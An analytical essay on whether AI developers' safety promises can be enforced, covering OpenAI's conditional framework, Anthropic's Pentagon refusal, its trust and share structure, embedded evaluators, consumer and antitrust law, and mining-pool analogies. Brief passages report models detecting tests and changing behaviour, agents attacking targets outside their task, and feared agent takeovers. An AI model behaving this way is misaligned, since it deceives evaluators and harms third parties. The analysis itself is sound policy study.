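In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on what other developers do. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protection a model needs before release. The first version, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that still tested above medium risk with safeguards in place. The 2025 version added that OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

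Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, but it would break its own rules if it used the clause without saying so publicly.

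The reasoning behind the clause has some force, but only when the two companies' models are close substitutes. In that case, if anyone can already get instructions for a dangerous virus from one model, the second company prevents little by refusing to give them. Otherwise, a second model without protection may add to the danger because it is cheaper, has more users, or succeeds at a step where the first one fails. The company would also be making this judgement just after a rival had gained an advantage by ignoring the risk.

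OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep its promise to stay more protective than a rival. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a reckless newcomer at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be the more careful of the two. If every other developer had the same clause, each could do the same, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

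A developer that makes its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint may be more honest than one that doesn't. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, then withdrew the promise when they didn't pause. OpenAI said in advance that its restraint depended on that of other developers, so users of its models can rely on it only as far as they can rely on the rest of the industry.

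### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic published its rewritten policy, it kept another promise at considerable cost. Its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and asked Anthropic to remove both prohibitions.

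Anthropic could have agreed to amend the contract, since only the two parties had to consent, but it refused. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons without people, and that using it for domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

The Trump administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand.

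Anthropic clearly kept this promise under pressure. It could have broken the promise and had a strong reason to, and its most powerful customer was threatening the company. The consequences turned out to be bearable. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI's deal, and that by April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. Nobody could have counted on that in February, when the designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that supplies the military.

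Anthropic faced quite different incentives in these two seemingly inconsistent decisions. By late February the dispute was public, so its employees and customers would have known at once if it had given in. By refusing, it lost one customer, though a large one, and could go on training better models for all the others. A pause would have stopped that training until the safeguards were ready, while competitors caught up. In the earlier calculation, the refusal had a high *d* and a limited temptation, while the pause had a doubtful *d* and a temptation that grew with every month of the race.

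The refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would limit its own power. The two prohibitions restricted what the Pentagon could do with Claude, so by insisting on them Anthropic kept a say over how the military used its technology. Officials objected to this because they did not think a private company should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. People who fear that government is too powerful will mostly side with Anthropic here. The episode could also reassure those who fear powerful AI companies that Anthropic has principles, but they could still worry about how much depended on those principles.

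### Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

These well-known cases may not be typical. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at a broader set. Seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-made images and sound.

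The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taken word for word from the original text. They answered each question for all 16 companies, 480 answers in total, using what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every answer independently and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. They discussed the rest with their co-authors to settle them.

The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent. The other ten averaged about 40. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

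These figures measure published evidence, which is only loosely related to compliance. If a company earns a point only when it keeps its promise and publishes that fact, the average of 17 percent could mean that only about one company in six protects its weights, or that all of them do but only about one in six says so. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief.

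The bias differs from one promise to another, as some of the results show.

| What companies promised | Result | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| To label AI-made images and sound | 92% on average | Half of the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default |
| To report what their models can do | 16 of 16 companies | Companies advertise this anyway |
| To reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% on average | A reward that nobody hears about attracts no reports, so silence probably means there is none |
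| To protect model weights | 17% on average | Secrecy can be part of good security |
| To share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies | Some sharing may be confidential |

The commitments in the first two rows resemble the staking services' promise to stay below 22 percent, because a company could keep them without changing what it did. A company that makes no images keeps a promise to label them without doing anything, and one that advertises its model's abilities would have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies state which actions they took because of a commitment. Among the eight companies that did make images or sound, the average for labelling was 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

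The method can also be too generous. Where a commitment was vague, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also excluded leaks and news reports, which treated companies equally but meant that each company supplied all the evidence about itself.

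The July 2023 White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that signed but never overtook the leaders could have argued that it had promised nothing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which closed that gap for the companies that signed it. The White House set up no system to monitor either group.

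The scores are most informative about the commitment to report publicly on models, because a missing document is itself a breach of that commitment. The researchers split it into seven questions, and OpenAI, the best performer overall, failed two. Unless the researchers overlooked something, OpenAI had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. The company could have published both quickly without revealing any security secrets.

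## What can hold an AI developer to its promise?

Two attorneys general won strict conditions from OpenAI in 2025 because the company wanted their consent to its restructuring. When a developer isn't seeking such consent, it needs someone else who can hold it to its promises if people are to believe them. This could be a trust that elects its directors, evaluators working in its offices, the model it trains, a regulator or a group of competitors. In each case, it matters who can release the company from its promise. Schelling's house buyer, for example, could escape his bet by paying the third party to cancel it.

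### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found that the company had reworded this purpose since its first charter, in 2021, which referred to humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Both versions are so broad that directors could defend almost any decision under them.

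Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. They need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made such a suit much easier to bring. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation before the sale, at which 2 percent of the company would have cost about $30 billion. At the closing price on 20 November, anyone with about 22,500 shares could sue. But courts accept any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

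Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a stronger reason to do so. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to further an aim rather than to benefit particular people. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and the number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. It can now elect four of seven. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the design keeps trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

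*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can choose and remove directors, and the company must warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Anthropic's trustees have been slow to use even their power to choose directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive breaks ties, so for about five months Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed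 to control. No public record shows the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's executives, so the trust is untested as a restraint.

The listing strengthened the founders. Anthropic now has five kinds of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
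| T | The trust | No | Elects four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their voting power, which issuing more shares does not dilute. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

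This protects Anthropic's promises from shareholders who might want faster growth, but not from the founders. North and Weingast argue that English kings became able to borrow when they gave Parliament power over the Crown, whereas Anthropic's founders had more votes after the listing than before it. Investors would have no power to make Anthropic keep a promise that the founders wanted to drop.

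The founders and the trust restrain each other to some extent. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a company can change its charter only if the board proposes the change and shareholders approve it. The trust elects most of the board and the founders have most of the shareholder votes, so neither could abandon the public purpose alone.

But the founders may be able to get around the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's 2024 charter, quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such provisions in the charter and assumed they were in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) read the new filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if employees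 joined them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, the staff decide whether the trust can stand up to the founders. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is discouraging. According to Fortune (2026), after the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many of them say they joined because of its caution. But they also own shares, so they would lose money if the trust stopped a profitable model.

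Fortune compares OpenAI's old board with the independent board that Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, kept after Unilever bought it. OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position because employees could take their skills to another company within days. Some people think boards that guard a mission have too much power. A critic told Fortune that the Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they liked, however much it cost Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever during a dispute over that board's decisions.

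The trustees might also struggle to judge when to intervene. They include the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it means the trustees would have to rely on others to assess technical questions, such as whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

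Control of the votes also does not free the company from its bills. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. The roughly $117 billion Anthropic raised in November would let it slow down for a while, but a board that wanted a long pause would still have to pay for the computers.

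### Evaluators inside the company

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions to judge whether anyone holds an organisation to account. Somebody must be able to see what the organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices meets all three, since the regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw its approval. Rost considers AI developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six arrangements in the study.

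Embedded evaluators mainly help with the first condition. The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from public information.

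Readers of the public version still have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, particularly for a company that wants the industry to go more slowly, because a description of what makes research faster also shows other developers how to do it. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold the same material, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

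The access did let METR contradict the company. In a separate review that month, METR judged that Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings, published five days earlier, may not have caused this admission, but they would have made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent.

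METR can publish its disagreement or leave, but it cannot penalize Anthropic, which can narrow METR's access or end the arrangement. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors, and the agency they work for can fine the bank or remove its managers. Most of the supervisors' findings stay secret, but this does less harm than Anthropic's redactions because a supervisor can act on a secret finding, whereas METR can only exert pressure through publicity.

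Supervisors with real power can also fail to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access would probably find it even harder to press for fixes.

AI evaluators face a problem that bank supervisors do not. As Rost notes, recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. An evaluator might therefore confirm that Anthropic had run every promised test and still not know whether the model was safe. Evaluators can more easily verify promises about what people do, such as waiting 14 days, than promises about how a model will behave.

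Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that communicating with METR was his job.

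OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It may be right, since a company must be able to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while raising a legitimate concern. But the dismissals can make other employees more guarded even if OpenAI is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. A colleague who cannot tell which conversation with METR broke the rules has good reason to say less in the next one. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *d*, the chance that outsiders catch a breach.

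The law gives such employees limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, shields staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to certain authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. It does not cover reports to METR. A company that wanted its evaluators to hear bad news could close this gap by agreeing in writing which subjects staff may discuss with them, and by letting someone outside management decide whether an employee had exceeded those limits.

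### A model trained to refuse

Anthropic has tried to make its own AI model, Claude, one of the restraints on its power. Claude's constitution tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically required. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to take part, as soldiers and officials can.

Under its constitution, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. A company that wins customers by selling a better model easily passes this test. The constitution therefore does not stop Anthropic from becoming dominant, though it might stop Anthropic's leaders from using Claude to rig an election or plan a coup.

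If Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but do nothing more. Even then, Anthropic tells it not to deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. Anthropic's leaders could therefore respond to a refusal by retraining the model until it agreed.

Anthropic deliberately chose to train Claude not to resist retraining, even when Claude believes Anthropic is acting wrongly. If Claude could resist in such cases, a Claude with bad judgement or bad values could do so too, and nobody would be able to correct it. But the same ability to fix a dangerous model would also let Anthropic remove a model's moral objections when they were inconvenient.

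*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical controls for monitoring or restricting AI models in use. It finds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls outside it may survive. Many of these methods already exist in commercial products, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates. Anthropic both trains and runs Claude, so it could remove both kinds of safeguards.

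Anthropic may not even need to retrain a model to avoid refusals. It wrote its constitution for its general-access Claude models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Someone who controlled one of those specialised models might never be refused.

The constitution probably offers the most protection against a small group inside the company. To get help from the ordinary version of Claude, a rogue executive would have to persuade it that the plan was legitimate or have it retrained. Retraining would take time, computing power and the help of other employees, any of whom might object. Embedded evaluators could make this harder by watching the training. They could also pose as Anthropic's leaders, ask Claude to help with an illegitimate plan, and publish how often it refused. Without such results, outsiders know only what Anthropic wants Claude to do.

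### When breaking a public promise becomes illegal

A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, even though such promises are usually not contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. Facebook, for example, settled such a case by accepting an FTC order in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Facebook had faced little penalty for breaking its original promises, but once it was under the order, it could no longer withdraw them by changing its privacy policy.

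In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had demanded documents from both companies, apparently about their safeguards, privacy policies and safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that the company expected the inquiry might bring costs and change how it designs its models (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not yet brought a case from the inquiry, so nobody knows whether it would treat a broken promise about safety like a broken promise about privacy.

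The agency would have an easier time with promises that customers rely on directly, such as a privacy policy that persuades them to give a company private data. It is harder to show that anyone subscribed to Claude because Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its research. Companies can also withdraw a promise before they break it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and deception law mainly punishes a company that acts against a promise while still making it.

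California's law deals with part of this problem. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids them from making materially false statements about those risks. Nobody has to show that a customer relied on the plan. A developer may change the plan but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would not deter a developer with that much revenue from skipping a safeguard to bring a model to market even a day earlier.

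Such laws must also specify whom they cover. California's applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Ansari points out that companies can now greatly improve a model's performance after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer. A developer could therefore reach a dangerous capability with a model below the threshold.

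Anthropic's listing added another kind of liability. People who buy shares in an initial offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, usually without having to show that the company knew it was false. American law protects many forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not those made in an initial offering. An insincere promise of restraint is therefore riskier in a registration document than in an essay.

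Companies will probably promise less as a result. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as saying that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did the same. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day wait, neither of which depended on its rivals. Mowshowitz also thought the filing understated the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The company's lawyers had good reason to prefer modest statements, since investors cannot sue over a promise the company never made.

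Securities law is also poorly suited to this purpose because it protects shareholders, who can recover money they lose because of a false statement. A company that secretly drops an expensive safeguard may make its shareholders richer, at least until something goes wrong, and the people it has endangered cannot sue under these laws unless they own shares.

An enforcer can be dangerous too, as merchant guilds were when they turned into cartels. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and earlier in 2026 his administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Even a proper investigation into broken promises could give the government leverage over a company that had annoyed it.

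### What three bills would make compulsory

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

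| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart | Closest voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The Accord's outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards before each threshold |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Anthropic's embedded evaluators and 14-day wait |

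The power to block a model is the largest change. An evaluator backed by this power could keep a model off the market, whereas one from METR can only report the problems it finds. The developer could also no longer drop its promise on its own. It could still lobby Congress or challenge the regulator in court, but both take longer than rewriting a policy.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how the companies operate. Its evaluators would answer to the government, as bank supervisors do, so a developer could not end their access because it disliked their findings. Nobody outside the company can recover anything when a developer breaks a voluntary promise, and the Act's liability rule would help with that. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could seek damages from the developer even if the developer had never promised to prevent this.

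Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right about the timing, most of the bill would start too late for that danger even if Congress passed it immediately. The best argument for voluntary promises as a bridge to legislation is that developers can adopt them quickly.

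A requirement for approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not limit a company's exclusive access to its unreleased models, which worried Davidson and colleagues. To limit that, the government would also need the power to stop a company from using a model internally, a power Amodei has proposed.

All three proposals would be control limits, and none would cap a company's size. The regulator would gain great power over which companies succeed, so Congress would need to restrain it too, for instance by making it publish the reasons for its decisions and letting companies appeal them.

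### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Developers could give each other a reason to hold back by agreeing on a shared pace, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically condemn agreements to limit output. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait 90 days before using each new model, a court could treat that as an agreement to compete less.

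The law has good reasons to distrust agreements between competitors to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing, from the 1950s onward, not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. Such an agreement can keep safer products from the public as well as dangerous ones, and the companies will describe it as responsible in either case.

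A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry could not excuse itself by claiming that competition was unsafe. AI developers could argue that the danger is far greater in their case, but they would be asking the Court for an exception it refused the engineers.

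Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to signal the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. An AI company that announced it would slow down if its competitors did the same would be acting in an uncomfortably similar way, though for a different purpose.

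Anthropic can lawfully wait 14 days because it decided to do so alone. Competitors may share ways of testing models and lobby together for a law that would bind all of them. The government can also approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives participants a defence against competition claims. Rivals therefore cannot easily replace the state as enforcers, because a serious agreement between them would first need the state's permission.

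Even a lawful agreement might entrench the companies that made it. Amodei acknowledges that when Anthropic calls for regulation, people accuse it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules that suit itself. If evaluators, tests and approvals cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on them at the third quarter's rate. A newcomer with $200 million in revenue would spend a quarter. Its founders could reasonably suspect that the leading developers supported the rules because they could afford them.

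Lawmakers can avoid much of this by applying the costly rules only to the most capable models. A newcomer would then face them only as it approached the frontier, and by then it would probably have raised billions of dollars for computing power anyway. This approach works less well if a small company finds a cheap way to reach the frontier.

A mandatory wait can help or hurt newcomers, depending on which models it covers. Suppose a leader finishes a new model three months before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. If a 90-day wait applies only to models that are better than any other company's, the leader has to wait but the rival does not, because the rival's model is no better than the leader's. Both can then start using their new models for research at about the same time. If the wait applies to every company's best model, the rival has to wait too, and the leader stays three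 months ahead.

The leaders would prefer the second version. They could defend it on safety grounds, since the follower's model is just as dangerous as the leader's and may have worse safeguards. But companies that already lead should not decide among themselves how much of the leader's advantage to give up for the sake of competition.

A lack of limits can also entrench a leader. If AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI, as METR found at Anthropic, the company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead may grow. A wait slows that process. This answers the critics only if a lead does grow this way. Anthropic and OpenAI still had roughly equal models in November 2026, despite Anthropic's faster progress, so a runaway leader remained a forecast, while a small company would have to pay for compliance immediately.

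## Do the pressures that shrank dominant pools act on AI developers?

Most of the dominant blockchain operators shrank, but their promises seem to have contributed little. GHash.IO had already lost its majority when it announced its 39.99 percent limit, and Lido's share of staked ether fell from about 32 percent to about 20 percent after it refused any limit. BTC Guild's plan to raise its fees may have driven some miners away, but a new rival was attracting its members at the same time. If similar pressures act on AI developers, weak promises may be enough. If not, the promises themselves would have to limit developers' power, which they never clearly did for blockchain operators.

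### Do large pools stop growing by themselves?

*Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and Li, 2021) argues that large pools naturally grow slowly. In its model, miners dislike risk and can divide their machines among several pools. A miner can then get a steady income from a few small pools instead of one large one, which removes much of the advantage of size.

Large pools also gain less from new members. Suppose a network has 100 units of computing power and a new miner joins a pool with one more. If the pool had 2 units, it now has 3 of 101, so its share rises by 0.97 percentage points. If it had 40 units, its share rises by only 0.59 points, because the total reward is fixed and more of the newcomer's income comes from the pool's existing members. The larger pool therefore prefers to charge a higher fee and attract fewer miners. Cong and colleagues found this pattern in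 data on Bitcoin pools' fees and sizes. They thought the real harm from pools was wasted electricity, since pools reduce miners' risk and this leads miners to buy more machines.

GHash.IO doesn't fit this account, because it charged no fee even when it was the largest pool. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) also doubts that the model explains much about actual concentration, and proposes a different restraint. Miners' income and savings depend on Bitcoin's health, so they have a reason to leave a pool that has grown too large.

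That reason is weak for a small miner, whose departure hardly changes the pool's size, but stronger for a large one. Romiti and colleagues found that in each of the three biggest pools they examined, fewer than 18 members received more than half of the payouts they could identify. A member of that size, such as BitFury in 2014, knows that the pool will shrink noticeably if it leaves.

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, studied the owners of mining machines and were much less optimistic. In their model, miners compete for a fixed reward, and each receives a part equal to its share of the computing power. If their costs are equal, they all end up the same size. If not, a miner with cost *c* per unit of computing power ends up with a share of

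1 − *c* / *c*\*

where *c*\* is the cost at which all the shares add up to 1. Miners with higher costs than that stay out. The table shows what happens if one miner's costs are 20 percent below everyone else's.

| Number of rivals | Share of the low-cost miner | Share of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 29% |
| 10 | 26% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 21% | 0.8% |

The low-cost miner keeps at least 20 percent however many rivals join. Economies of scale concentrate mining further. Arnosti and Weinberg model them by making rewards proportional to computing power raised to an exponent *α* greater than 1. A miner then needs at least 1 − 1/*α* of the rewards to break even. If *α* is 1.1, the minimum is about 9 percent, so at most 11 miners can break even, even if all have the same costs. An established miner can sometimes keep out a newcomer whose costs are lower than its own.

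Both papers could be right, because a pool uses other people's machines while a miner owns its own. An AI developer is more like a miner, since it controls its models and owns or rents its computers. The more worrying model is therefore the better guide to AI. An important difference is that Bitcoin miners divide a fixed reward, while spending on AI is growing quickly, so a new AI company can grow without taking customers from the leaders.

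### Who can leave, and what do they take with them?

A miner can leave a pool in minutes by entering another pool's address, and the new pool will pay about the same. A business can sometimes connect to a different AI model almost as quickly, but it then has to check that the new model does the work reliably and rewrite instructions tuned to the old one. For anything important, this probably takes weeks or months. Customers sometimes leave on principle, as when some ChatGPT users moved to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

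When miners leave a pool, they take away the computing power that made it dangerous. When customers leave an AI developer, it loses revenue but keeps the chips that served them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent for research that makes models more capable. If a third of its customers left, the company could move about 6 percent of its total computing power from serving them to that research. Lost revenue would eventually force it to give up some chips, but until then a boycott could speed up the research that worried people.

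Many people affected by AI are not customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. The OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei attacked targets unrelated to their task, and the targets' owners could not have prevented this by choosing another supplier. People who use a blockchain without mining have more options. They can sell their coins, or wait longer before accepting a payment, as Coinbase did when ViaBTC had most of Zcash's hashrate.

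### Would dominance damage what the developer owns?

A pool that becomes dominant may frighten Bitcoin's users and lower the price of the coins it earns. This may be a weak restraint. Arnosti and Weinberg left it out of their model because they thought speculation explained most changes in Bitcoin's price. But if dominance does affect the price, the effect is probably negative.

Unlike a dominant pool, an AI developer usually benefits from extending its lead, which makes its model more useful to customers and its shares more attractive to investors. Dominance might eventually provoke hostile laws, but the developer profits from it until then.

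An accident would be more damaging, though competitors might benefit from it. If people lose confidence in Bitcoin, every miner earns less, but customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. He would have less need to say so if one company's failure hurt business for all of them.

### Can outsiders see how far ahead a developer is?

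Anyone could count GHash.IO's blocks within hours, but outsiders learn about an AI developer's lead later, and mostly from the developer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic's report included an unreleased model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold this model back, such as the risk of helping others speed up, but the model's existence meant that the company was further ahead than its public products suggested.

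Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then limit capabilities research to 15 percent of their computing power. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent a disaster, so they say governments should use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

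Of the proposals for AI, this one is most like GHash.IO's cap, because it sets a percentage that an outsider could check. But it limits how a company uses its own computers, not how much of the world's computing power it holds. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the computing power taken from research goes to customers, whose share of the company's total rises from 19 to 51 percent. A company that obeyed this cap might therefore end up with more users and revenue.

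### Is there anything like 51 percent?

The nearest equivalent so far comes from OpenAI, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), who quotes him in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit than they are.

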